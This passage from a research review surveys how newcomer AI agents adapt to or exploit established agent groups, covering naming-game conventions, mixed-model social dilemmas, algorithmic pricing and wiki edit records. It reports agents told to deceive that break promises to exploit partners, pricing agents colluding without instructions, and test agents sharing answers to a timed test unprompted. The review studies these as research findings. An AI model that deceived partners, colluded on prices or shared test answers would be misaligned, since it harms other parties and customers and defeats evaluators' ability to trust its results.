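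In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents in fixed networks, where each dealt with only three neighbours, and gave them memories of two, five or ten meetings. Some networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. In the others, which the researchers call centralised, agents formed clusters or were further apart. The table shows how long groups took to settle and how often partners matched in the last 50 of 1,600 meetings.

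| | Meetings until settled, memory of 2 | Meetings until settled, memory of 10 | Final match rate, memory of 2 | Final match rate, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised** | 419 | 615 | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| **Centralised** | 926 | 190 | 94.2% | 89.1% |

Agents had "settled" once the number of conventions in use stopped falling, even if several remained. With long memories, clustered agents settled quickly because each neighbourhood soon agreed on a letter, but different neighbourhoods often agreed on different ones. More conventions remained when agents had longer memories, in both kinds of network, and more remained in centralised networks than in decentralised ones.

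A newcomer to such a group may therefore learn its neighbours' convention perfectly and still fail with agents elsewhere. It would do worst as a bridge between clusters. In all eight networks, agents in those positions matched their partners less often because their neighbours used conflicting letters, and a longer memory made this worse by retaining more of the conflicting choices. If an operator assigns a new agent to pass work between two established teams, a low score may reflect the agent's position more than its ability.

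A newcomer's position in the network also affects how much it can change. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from the four models. In a network where a few agents had many connections and most had few, the median critical mass was 16% with committed agents placed at random, 3% when they had the most connections, and 35% when they had the fewest. A new model that coordinates many other agents could thus have influence far out of proportion to its numbers.

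For most models, groups were also easier to tip when each agent could meet only its neighbours in a network than when everyone could meet. Overturning the strong word in Phi-4 populations took a median of 29% when any agent could meet any other, but 13% when each had four fixed neighbours. This fits the theory that a new convention can spread from one neighbourhood to the next. Llama was an exception, with strong words that were harder to overturn in the sparse network, at 31% against 24%. The network affected how fast groups agreed much more often than it affected which word won.

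### The dispute over training data

Language models' training data includes material about coordination games, and perhaps about the naming game itself. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that this could explain Ashery and colleagues' results. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game, described repeating a successful move as the best strategy, and predicted rapid agreement. They also objected that agreement is trivial if agents simply keep the last word that worked.

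In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that the model was describing a two-player game. Every model they asked made the same assumption. If each agent locked in its first successful letter, different pairs would lock in different letters and the group would never agree. Agents have to respond to later partners for one letter to win. Training data also could not easily explain why a Llama 3.1 group abandoned a settled letter without any committed agents, since a model that recalled the standard advice would have kept it.

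These arguments make it unlikely that the models were just reproducing a remembered outcome. The rule each agent follows may still depend on training, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model might infer from prior knowledge that it should repeat a success. They also cite the success of committed minorities, but this is compatible with a rule that depends on training, because an agent that has learned to match its recent partners will also follow a persistent minority.

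In practice, an entrant would have to adapt outside such a game, and an agent that recognises a coordination problem when the instructions list points for matching might not recognise one in a refund log. Minegishi and colleagues found that agents reached agreement without any reward or stated goal, which is some evidence that points are unnecessary. But the researchers still told the agents that players were repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing, a clearer hint than most working agents would get.

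### Shared behaviour and shared norms

Agents that all use the same word may not have a norm, or even a convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the regularity in Flint and colleagues' large groups is not a norm, because repeated runs under the same conditions no longer produce different results. If every group of a given model ends up with the same word, that word may reflect the model more than the group.

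Lewis's definition of a convention is less strict. It requires that agents would follow another practice if the others did, and experiments with committed agents test this directly. A population has a convention in his sense if it always chooses the strong word from a fresh start but switches when enough partners use the weak one. A population that never switches, like the DeepSeek population that kept word II against any number of committed agents, looks more like a collection of agents with the same habit. A newcomer can then reach agreement with the population only by adapting to it.

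Norms also involve views about what agents should do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) measured these views separately from behavior, using a game that twelve agents played in groups of four. In each round, an agent received 10 tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the four. Each contributed token therefore produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 0.4 to the agent that gave it. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable.

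Agents came to agree on both, but more closely on what was typical. The two answers also helped to predict behaviour, since agents tended to move their next contribution toward what they had answered. However, asking the questions and showing agents their own answers in later rounds raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens on average, depending on the model. Agents that aren't prompted to think about expectations may therefore behave differently.

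The same researchers then ran one of the few experiments that vary when newcomers arrive. They replaced four of the twelve agents after either 10 or 20 rounds. The newcomers started with a standard for acceptable contributions half as high as the group's, but they could change it. Although they made up a third of the population, more than the critical mass for human groups, the group's earlier standard largely recovered. Five rounds after the later replacement, the difference between newcomers and incumbents had almost disappeared, but some of it remained after the earlier one.

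This suggests that a longer-established group absorbs adaptable newcomers more fully, at least with the four small models tested. Recovery was best when agents could discuss their contributions before making them, so a newcomer may adapt faster if incumbents explain what they do. The newcomer also had a material reason to resist, because the incumbents' standard required it to give up more of its own tokens, whereas in the naming game adapting only raises the newcomer's score.

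## Experiments: who gains when different models mix

In the naming game, a newcomer that adopts the local word benefits itself and everyone it meets. When agents share a bill, pay into a common fund or compete for the same customers, one agent's habits can earn money for another. Several recent experiments mixed language models from different developers, or of different strengths, in one group and compared what each earned. The Concordia contest also included conflicts of interest, but all its entries ran on the same model.

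These experiments vary which models interact and how many agents run each one. In nearly all of them, every agent starts at the same time, so even a minority that a paper calls an "invader" is not joining agents with established habits.

### Announcements that only one side takes seriously

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced to the group what it would do, and then acted. The announcements were free and non-binding, and the agents made them in a fixed order. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated one another's reliability from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again when planning the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

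One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. A diner that switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only 1.2 of that. It ends up 3.8 better off, and each of the others loses 1.2. All five earn 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

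Groups made up only of Llama agents nearly always ordered the cheap dish and earned 2.99 each. Groups of GPT or Claude agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. The table shows what happened when one agent joined four of another model and announced first.

| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent earned | Each of the others earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
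| **Llama** | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| **Claude** | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **GPT** | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **GPT** | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| **Claude** | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |

Llama scored highest among its own copies but lowest among agents running other models. A diner that always orders the expensive dish earns at least 2 whatever the others do, so the lone Llama agent lost by ordering the cheap dish. If the GPT agents always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's payoff among them implies that it ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds. The same calculation gives about 52% among Claude agents.

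Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models interpret announcements. Llama behaves as if an announcement were a commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT and Claude behave as if announcements were cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect payoffs. The gap lasted from the first round through the tenth, even though the Llama agent saw after every round which agents had broken their word. The Llama agent did worse when it announced last, with 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

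The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In all-Llama groups, agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, breaking their announcements 98% of the time. Agents that took announcements as commitments should have expected expensive orders from one another. The researchers also measured how often each side's actions matched the other's announcements. Lone Llama agents that announced first matched the GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time, and the GPT agents matched Llama's 43% of the time, which fits the explanation. With Claude, the figures were 55% for Llama and 80% for Claude, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. But a match is weak evidence either way, since an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match any partner that announces it.

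GPT and Claude agents gained at Llama's expense, because they earned more with a Llama agent at the table than among their own copies. They still earned less than the 3 that everyone would have earned if all five had ordered the cheap dish. In the reverse arrangement, a lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99 while they fell to 1.95, so it exploited them even by comparison with mutual cooperation. If the Llama agents had been an established team, the newcomer would have been exploiting them.

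A Claude agent among GPT agents lost nothing, because both models ordered the expensive dish in every round. In the first round, about 90% of the agents announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they all announced the expensive dish truthfully. Their reliability ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4, while everyone still earned 2. Agents can therefore rate each other as more reliable just because they have become honest about their choices, even if they still don't cooperate.

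### Large gaps without harm, and harm without a gap

The payoff gap between newcomer and majority is an unreliable measure of exploitation, as two of the other games show. In the El Farol game, each agent decides whether to go to a bar. Those who go earn 10 if fewer than half of the group turns up and lose 5 otherwise, while those who stay home earn 0. Llama agents nearly always stayed home. A lone Claude agent that announced last among four of them earned 8.55, while they earned 0.04. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this game as small, but this gap, which appears in their full results, is the largest in the study. The Claude agent took nothing from the others, because they were leaving the bar empty.

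In the Weakest Link game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. Groups of only Claude agents always chose 5 and earned the maximum of 5 each. With one Llama agent among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 3.87 and the Claude agents 3.71. A tester who compared only these two nearly equal scores would miss that each Claude agent earned about 1.3 less per round than in an all-Claude group.

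The number of agents running each model can also change who gains. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents 1.53, the opposite of the result for a lone Llama agent. Shi and colleagues do not explain the reversal. With three Claude agents, the two Llama agents still did much worse, earning 0.64 against 3.34. An operator therefore cannot predict from announcements alone which agents will exploit which, and would have to test the mixture it plans to run.

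### One missing payment

Huynh and colleagues used a game without announcements, the collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all the savings with probability *p*. A player that contributes *x* in total therefore expects

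40 − *x* if the pool reaches 120, and (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*) if it does not

An equal share of the target is 20, or 2 per round. Each player keeps 20 if everyone contributes this share, and an average of 40(1 − *p*) if no one contributes anything. Meeting the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only when *p* is above one half.

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models, and 1,500 of these games mixed two models. Most models contributed about the same amount regardless of the risk. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 in nearly every round. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share and often kept contributing after the target was secured.

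Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target of 120 units. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Five Gemini agents contribute 100 units in total, and a Qwen agent that skips the last round contributes 18, which leaves the group 2 short. At a 90% risk of disaster, the Gemini agents' average payoff fell from 20.0 to 9.2. The Qwen agent earned 9.5, more than its partners but less than half of what it would have earned by contributing 2 more units.

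Other groups did well with the same newcomer. Five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in all 30 games, because the Claude agents tended to contribute slightly more than their share. Gemini agents contribute exactly their share, which is most efficient when all six agents do it but leaves no margin for a partner that contributes differently.

Grok's excess payments had the opposite effect. Groups of one Grok agent and five Qwen agents reached the target in 25 of 30 games, whereas groups of six Qwen agents almost never did. Generous incumbents can also benefit a newcomer. At 90% risk, a lone GPT-5.6 Luna agent among five Grok agents earned 30.6, while the Grok agents earned 5.8. The Grok agents were not worse off for its presence, since they averaged only 2.6 in all-Grok groups.

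### Selection within one group and across many

In any group of six, an agent that contributes less earns more than its partners, because all six share the same pool and face the same disaster. Huynh and colleagues asked what happens when operators copy models that earn more. They applied Fermi imitation to the measured payoffs, with newcomer models arriving one at a time, and calculated the long-run share of time each model would make up the whole population.

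In a population of six, all playing at one table, Qwen dominated 89% of the time when the risk of disaster was 10%, 66% when it was 50%, and 47% when it was 90%. This was bad for the group, and at 90% risk the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

In a population of thirty, with six agents drawn at random for each group, Gemini dominated virtually all the time at the two higher risks, and its groups always reached the target. The payoffs at 90% risk show why population size matters so much. Suppose one Qwen agent joins 29 Gemini agents. It earns 9.5 because its group usually fails. A Gemini agent has only a 5 in 29 chance of being in that group, where it earns 9.2. Otherwise it earns 20, so its average is about 18.1. With an intensity of selection of 1, as in the main results, a Gemini agent that compares itself with the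 Qwen agent copies it about once in 5,500 comparisons.

In the reverse case, a lone Gemini agent among 29 Qwen agents earns 2.0, while the Qwen agents earn about 2.2. The gap is small because nearly every table fails whatever the Gemini agent does. A Qwen agent that compares itself with the Gemini agent therefore copies it about 46% of the time. Gemini can spread by luck this way until some tables have enough Gemini agents to succeed, whereas Qwen has almost no chance of spreading among Gemini agents.

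The change does not require a large population. With one Qwen agent and six Gemini agents, a Gemini agent has a one-in-six chance of missing the damaged table and averages about 11.0, more than Qwen's 9.5. Huynh and colleagues found that Gemini became the long-run winner with seven or more agents at 90% risk and with eight or more at 50% risk. At 10% risk, Qwen won in the larger population too, because missing a target then reduces earnings only slightly. A lone Gemini agent among five Qwen agents earned 18.0, compared with their 19.6.

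An operator that ranks agents only against their own teammates, as in the six-agent population, may keep the agent that lowers everyone's earnings. Comparing agents across many teams reveals that loss. But the winner can change when selection is weak or when one candidate drops out, and it also depends on the prompt. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7, so it was no longer the model that held back.

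Models arrive one at a time only in the calculation. In the games that supplied the payoffs, both models started together with an empty history, so an established Gemini team had no chance to learn that its new partner skips the last round and to contribute a little more before then.

### A better model that many agents share

A newcomer can also lose its advantage because too many others share it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports a pilot study of this using the minority game. In each round, eleven agents choose side A or side B at the same time. Those on the smaller side gain 1 and the rest lose 1. The agents see which side won in the last three rounds and their own record, but not which models the others use. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

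Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly toward one side, choosing it with probability ½ + *ε*. A stronger agent detects the lean and chooses the other side with probability *q*. Let *f* be the share of stronger agents. The weaker agents pull the vote toward their side with a force of 2*ε*(1 − *f*), and the stronger ones pull it back with a force of (2*q* − 1)*f*. The two forces balance when

*f* = 2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1)

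Below this share, the stronger agents usually end up on the smaller side and win. Above it, they may herd, each still choosing against the weaker agents' lean even though this now usually makes their side the larger one. Or they may split between the two sides and share the remaining gains. The pilot gave estimates of 0.039 for *ε* and 0.737 for *q*, which put this share at about 14%, between one and two agents out of eleven.

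The table compares the stronger model's measured advantage in points per round with what herding and sharing would each produce.

| Stronger agents out of 11 | Measured advantage | If they herd | If they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| **2** | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| **3** | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| **6** | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measurements match the herding column. Copies of the stronger model tended to choose the same side, with a correlation of about 0.24, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. Groups of eleven stronger agents lost 0.40 per agent per round, compared with 0.26 for groups of eleven weaker ones.

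This is a small pilot, with one pair of models, one prompt and only one to three runs for each mixture. The lone agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be zero. The reversal at six agents is larger, but it is based on only two runs and does not require any skill at reading the crowd, because six agents out of eleven that follow the same rule will be the majority whichever side the rule picks. Chong and colleagues also tried giving every agent a private random number to vary its choices. The stronger agents then acted less alike in two of the three mixtures where the researchers could compare them, but their advantage did not return.

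Consistency helped the larger models in Minegishi and colleagues' naming games, but consistency among copies is a handicap in the minority game. A supplier's new model may therefore gain from being widespread when agents need to match, but lose when they need to differ, such as when choosing a time to use a busy server. The pilot kept each model's share of agents fixed throughout, so it does not show how agents would respond as a new model gradually became common.

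### Deceivers that can talk

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that letting agents talk helped protect a group from a newcomer with bad intentions in one game but made matters much worse in another. All the agents ran on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The researchers instructed each agent to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive, and told the deceptive ones to mislead others for their own benefit.

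In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lasting 30 rounds, the program reversed each agent's chosen action with a probability of 10%, so an agent could not tell whether a defection was deliberate. A single defection could start a cycle of retaliation between two neutral agents if they could not exchange messages. Messages let them explain what had happened and agree to cooperate again. After both had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages, compared with 9% without them. Deceptive agents also promised to cooperate but broke 84% of those promises, and their partners stopped cooperating with them.

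The researchers ran their replicator analysis on 2,000 resamples of the games. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents was stable against small numbers of the other types in 26% of resamples. With messages, selection removed the deceptive agents, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70%.

In the second game, four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up pollution. Cleaning earned the agent nothing but kept the apples growing for everyone. The table gives payoffs per round for a lone agent and for each of its three partners.

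| Lone agent and partners | No messages: lone agent | No messages: each partner | Messages: lone agent | Messages: each partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive among benevolent** | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| **Deceptive among neutral** | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| **Neutral among benevolent** | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |
| **Benevolent among deceptive** | 1.86 | 2.64 | 0.79 | 3.32 |

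A deceptive agent took nearly twice as much from three benevolent ones when the agents could send messages. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. Their partners cleaned more often with messages than without, so the group produced more apples, but the deceptive agent's gain was larger than the group's total increase.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can refuse to cooperate with only the partner that cheated it, but in the apple game cleaning benefits everyone, so an agent cannot punish the deceiver without also hurting the two honest partners. The Diner's Dilemma has the same problem, because a diner that retaliates with an expensive order raises everyone's bill. Communication is therefore a better safeguard when incumbents can withdraw their cooperation from one agent at a time.

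Messages also reduced the advantage of a neutral agent among benevolent ones from 4.03 to 1.50. This suggests that messages make a newcomer without deceptive instructions easier to persuade to do its part. But the experiment used a single small model and told some agents to deceive. It shows how well a deceptive strategy does while it is rare, but not how often a newly released model would adopt one.

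Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, came a little closer to studying repeated arrival. They ran Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with 24 agents, in which classic strategies played against language models and high-scoring types became more numerous after each phase. In one tournament, they added a randomly acting agent in every phase. But the language models saw only their history with the current opponent, so the population had no shared history that a newcomer lacked.

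### Entry into markets run by algorithms

Economists have studied a similar problem with pricing software. The best-known experiment, in Emilio Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price will bring in each situation. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they still learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one seller cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

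These high prices depend on a convention for responding to price cuts, which an entrant may not know. An entrant that charged less would win customers at first, but then the incumbents would punish it. If it kept its price low throughout, it could gain again each time they tried to return to the high price. Whether it would earn more this way than by charging the high price too depends on how long the punishment lasts and whether the incumbents keep learning.

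Calvano and colleagues also tried a version in which one seller entered and left the market at random, staying for long periods each time. The programs still learned to price above the competitive level. This is one of the few experiments in which an agent's presence changes over time, but that seller was learning too, and it came and went many times during training. Unlike a newly released agent, it was familiar to the others by the end, and they had learned what to do both with and without it.

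*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, first published in 2024, found that pricing agents built on language models can also reach high prices without instructions to collude. Small differences in the wording of the prompt affected how high the prices went. Two sellers using the same model could therefore price differently, and an entrant could not infer an incumbent's pricing habits from the model's name.

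In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested more directly how pricing programs fare against unfamiliar competitors. The programs had learned to collude in training, but outside that setting collusion consistently broke down and prices fell to the competitive level. The programs had fitted their strategies too closely to their training rivals, much as self-play agents in Hanabi learn codes that new partners cannot read. When the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could learn, collusion survived the change of rivals.

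This experiment varied familiarity, not the order of arrival, but it suggests that an entrant could disrupt high prices just by not knowing the incumbents' convention. Customers would then pay less and the incumbents would earn less, as would the entrant if it could otherwise have joined the collusion.

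## Observation: newcomers in open-ended agent communities

In experiments, newcomers arrive only if a researcher schedules them, and few researchers do. In open communities, agents arrive at any time, and some communities keep public records of what each agent wrote. Researchers can use these records to compare earlier and later arrivals, but the two groups often also differ in their tasks, instructions and owners.

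Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a few small German wikis to share answers to a timed test, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, Giordano De Marzo, Nicola Alboré and David Garcia analysed the record of their edits.

Each agent faced five or six variations of one question about public statistics, with a wait after each. An agent on its fourth question could write down the earlier questions and its answers, which helped another agent still on its second. The median account was active for two hours, and the agents remembered nothing afterwards, but pages typically stayed up for about fifteen days. A newcomer therefore dealt mostly with pages whose authors had gone, and few established agents were left to refuse, exploit or adjust to it.

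### Choosing a page and a name

The main analysis covers the 1,201 account names used to write at least once on a page about test questions. Of these, 403 began by creating a new page and 798 by adding to an existing one. The wiki had no index, so agents found pages mainly through a list of the latest edits, which De Marzo and colleagues call the feed. When an agent added to a page for the first time, that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. Agents chose among the visible pages roughly in proportion to the number of those lines each one took up.

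Pages with many lines in the feed also tend to have many past authors, so the researchers separated the two effects. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, a page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page with one. Among pages about equally visible in the feed, having a few past authors roughly doubled a page's chances, but having fifty helped no more than that. A page that started late could therefore compete with an older one if somebody had edited it recently.

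Agents also needed account names, which they built from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. If 20% of the last thirty names included "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. Older names had little influence. About two of the five most common pieces changed from one day to the next.

A simple simulation produced almost the same pattern. Each simulated newcomer forms its name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93% chance of copying from a random name among the last thirty, and otherwise it invents one. The simulation ended with 252 different pieces, and the most popular appeared 477 times, compared with 432 in the real record.

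The simulation also shows why most inventions disappear, and that this can happen even if no agent has anything against them. Thirty names contain ninety pieces, and the next thirty newcomers choose ninety more, about 84 of which are copies. A newly invented piece is therefore copied about 0.93 times on average before it drops out of view, and there is a 39% chance that it isn't copied at all. A few pieces become very common by luck.

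### The copying rule

The newcomer's third choice was how to word its message. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 conventions that each had two competing forms. Two were terms coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of the test. Seven were pairs of near-synonyms, such as "relay" and "bridge", and eight were typographic habits, such as writing "1,234" or "1234". For a convention with forms A and B, the rule they fitted is

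P(A) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × share

Here P(A) is the probability that an agent writes A, and "share" is the proportion of earlier uses on the page that are A. The numbers *a* and *b* represent the agent's own habits. An agent that sees only B still writes A with probability *a*, and one that sees only A still writes B with probability *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.045 and 80% of the earlier uses are "R4", the agent writes "R4" with probability 0.045 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.77.

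The sum of *a* and *b* averaged 0.09 for coined terms, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typographic habits. This order makes sense because a new agent is unlikely to use a coined term from the wiki before seeing it, but already has its own way of writing numbers.

In 348 cases, an agent's first use of a convention was on a page where most earlier uses took one form, while most of the last thirty uses across the wiki took the other. The agent chose the page's form 72% of the time. In later uses, when the page's main form differed from the account's earlier form, the account switched to the page's form 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for the other conventions.

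As a result, the wiki never became uniform. Two uses on the same page were on average 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages. A simulation based on the copying rule gave a gap of 15 points. An agent that had adapted to the usage on one page could differ from the usage on the next, as in the clustered networks of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, but on the wiki it usually adjusted quickly.

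### How long an early lead lasts

De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can set the convention for everyone who comes later. They do not calculate how long this influence lasts. The derivation below follows from their rule if every use stays on the page and counts equally, but it is not theirs.

Suppose the page has *n* uses and a share *x* of them are A. The next use is A with probability *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*x*, so the expected change in the share is

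[*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*x* − *x*] / (*n* + 1) = −(*a* + *b*)(*x* − *h*) / (*n* + 1)

where *h* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the share that the agents' own habits would produce in the long run. Call *x* − *h* the lead. Each new use reduces it on average by a fraction (*a* + *b*)/(*n* + 1) of its size. These reductions get smaller as the page grows, and together they make the lead shrink in proportion to

*n*^−(*a* + *b*)

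Suppose nine of the first ten uses on a page are "R4", and *a* and *b* are both 0.045. Habit alone would give "R4" a 50% share, so its lead is 40 points. After 1,000 uses, the expected lead is about 26 points, which means "R4" makes up about 76% of all uses. The table gives the same calculation for each kind of convention.

| Kind of convention | *a* + *b* | Lead left after tenfold growth | Lead left after hundredfold growth | Growth that halves the lead |
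|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coined terms** | 0.09 | 81% | 66% | about 2,200-fold |
| **Near-synonyms** | 0.23 | 59% | 35% | about 20-fold |
| **Typographic habits** | 0.28 | 52% | 28% | about 12-fold |

An early lead fades slowly rather than becoming permanent. In practice the difference may matter little to a newcomer, since the pages about test questions received fewer than six edits each on average. Editing on most of them stopped long before an early lead could fade.

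Agents that copy forms in proportion to their use preserve a lead but do not add to it. The rule therefore also differs from increasing returns, where a leading option can eventually win every new user. Each additional use of a form raises its chances by a similar small step, so the rule does not produce a critical mass. If one use in ten came from newcomers that always wrote "#4", the long-run share of "R4" would fall from 50% to about 22%, without a sudden switch.

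A new model with different habits would change *a* and *b*. Suppose 86 of the 100 uses on a page are "1,234", and only a new model writes there from then on. If its habits are 0.04 for "1,234" and 0.24 for "1234", the share of "1,234" would eventually fall to 14%, but it would still be about 52% after 900 more uses. The old agents' convention can therefore remain in their records long after the agents are gone.

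A convention's lead would fade much sooner if agents saw only the last thirty uses. It would then halve about every 115 uses for coined terms and every 34 for typographic habits, however long the convention had existed. An operator who regularly clears a shared log would therefore help a new agent's habits take hold, but the team would also lose useful conventions.

The figures for typographic habits are the least certain. When De Marzo and colleagues looked only at each account's first use, they found that the probability of writing a form rose by 0.86 percentage points for each percentage point of its share on the page. That would make *a* + *b* 0.14 and leave 52% of a lead after hundredfold growth, instead of 28%. But the 0.86 comes from pooling eight conventions with different defaults, which tends to make copying look stronger than it is, so 28% is probably closer. All these figures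 are averages, and a young page can drift far from them by chance.

### Copying or a common cause

Nobody logged what the agents read, so De Marzo and colleagues say only that exposure predicts what the agents wrote, not that exposure caused it.

The main alternative explanation is that agents wrote alike because they had similar tasks. Groups of agents received the same task at about the same time, and some names included the source of the test question, such as "OECD", which was common in names on 20 June. If many tests that day used OECD data, successive newcomers might have chosen the name independently. Agents with the same task also tended to meet on the same page, so even without copying, the page could have predicted their wording better than the feed did. The coined terms are the best evidence against this explanation. Agents that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" just 5% of the time, and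 it is hard to see why the task alone would make their choice between the two depend on the page.

A researcher could settle the matter by randomly assigning copies of one model to see different versions of a page. *More than Independent* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which copies of a model take the same quiz on a simplified version of the wiki. Each copy has some of the answers in private notes and is instructed not to share them. The experiment varies the number of copies to test whether collusion is more common with more copies, which nobody could do with the original incident.

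The agents on the wiki all came from one company's tests and were probably very similar, so the copying rule may not hold for other models. Models do differ in whether they leave anything for others to copy. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could save an intermediate result in a store that their instructions described as a convenience for themselves. Their partners, who did not know that other agents existed, could find it there. When the agents' tasks depended on each other, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano always saved the result, Claude Sonnet 5 saved it in 9 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash saved it in none of 100. If Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 in a team that relied on such notes, the notes would stop, even if the new agent read everything the old ones had left.

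The wiki study also measures how newcomers wrote, not how they scored on the test. Later agents had more answers to read, which may have helped them, but they may also have copied more mistakes. The edit record therefore shows that newcomers adapted, but not whether they benefited from adapting.

### Coined names that rarely spread

De Marzo and colleagues kept only conventions with at least 100 uses, so their results show how newcomers treat terms that have already spread, but are less informative about whether a newcomer's own term will catch on. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) followed coined names from the start. They used 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network.

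In every setting the agents coined many names, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had seen, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Both results fit the wiki, where agents copied what they saw and most inventions were copied only a few times. But copying in proportion to exposure cannot fully explain which names spread, because shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. A newcomer's term may therefore be more likely to spread if it is short and names something others need to discuss.

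Price and colleagues ran follow-up experiments in which agents labelled objects with no distinguishing features. Separate populations settled on different labels, so the labels did not come from the model alone. An agent that moved to another population would have to learn that population's labels.

In Emergence World, researchers let eight small groups of agents interact for days or weeks. The agents have roles and memories, earn and spend a currency, and vote on their own constitution (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language*, 2026). A few terms became so familiar that agents stopped explaining them, and Baronchelli (2026) discusses examples in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. In one world, agents called reviewers who were independent of the work "cold hands". Agents in another used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to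 warn that others could hold an agent's past behaviour against it.

A newcomer might guess what "the ledger remembers" means, but it would probably need context to understand "cold hands". It could also mistake a warning about its reputation for a remark about bookkeeping, and so misjudge how much was at stake. These are inferences, since the published examples concern agents that were present while the terms developed. The experimenters also ran each world only once. Baronchelli concludes that such terms can arise but that nobody yet knows how reliably.

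Arriving early may matter less than which model an agent runs on. *KoAGE* (2026) formed groups of four agents, each running on a different model (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Solar Pro 4 or Claude Sonnet 5), and had them discuss things whose existing Korean names none of them knew. The groups settled on 31 shared names, 25 of them proposed by GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3 Flash. The agent that spoke first proposed the shared name in 8 sessions, about as often as expected by chance in a group of four.

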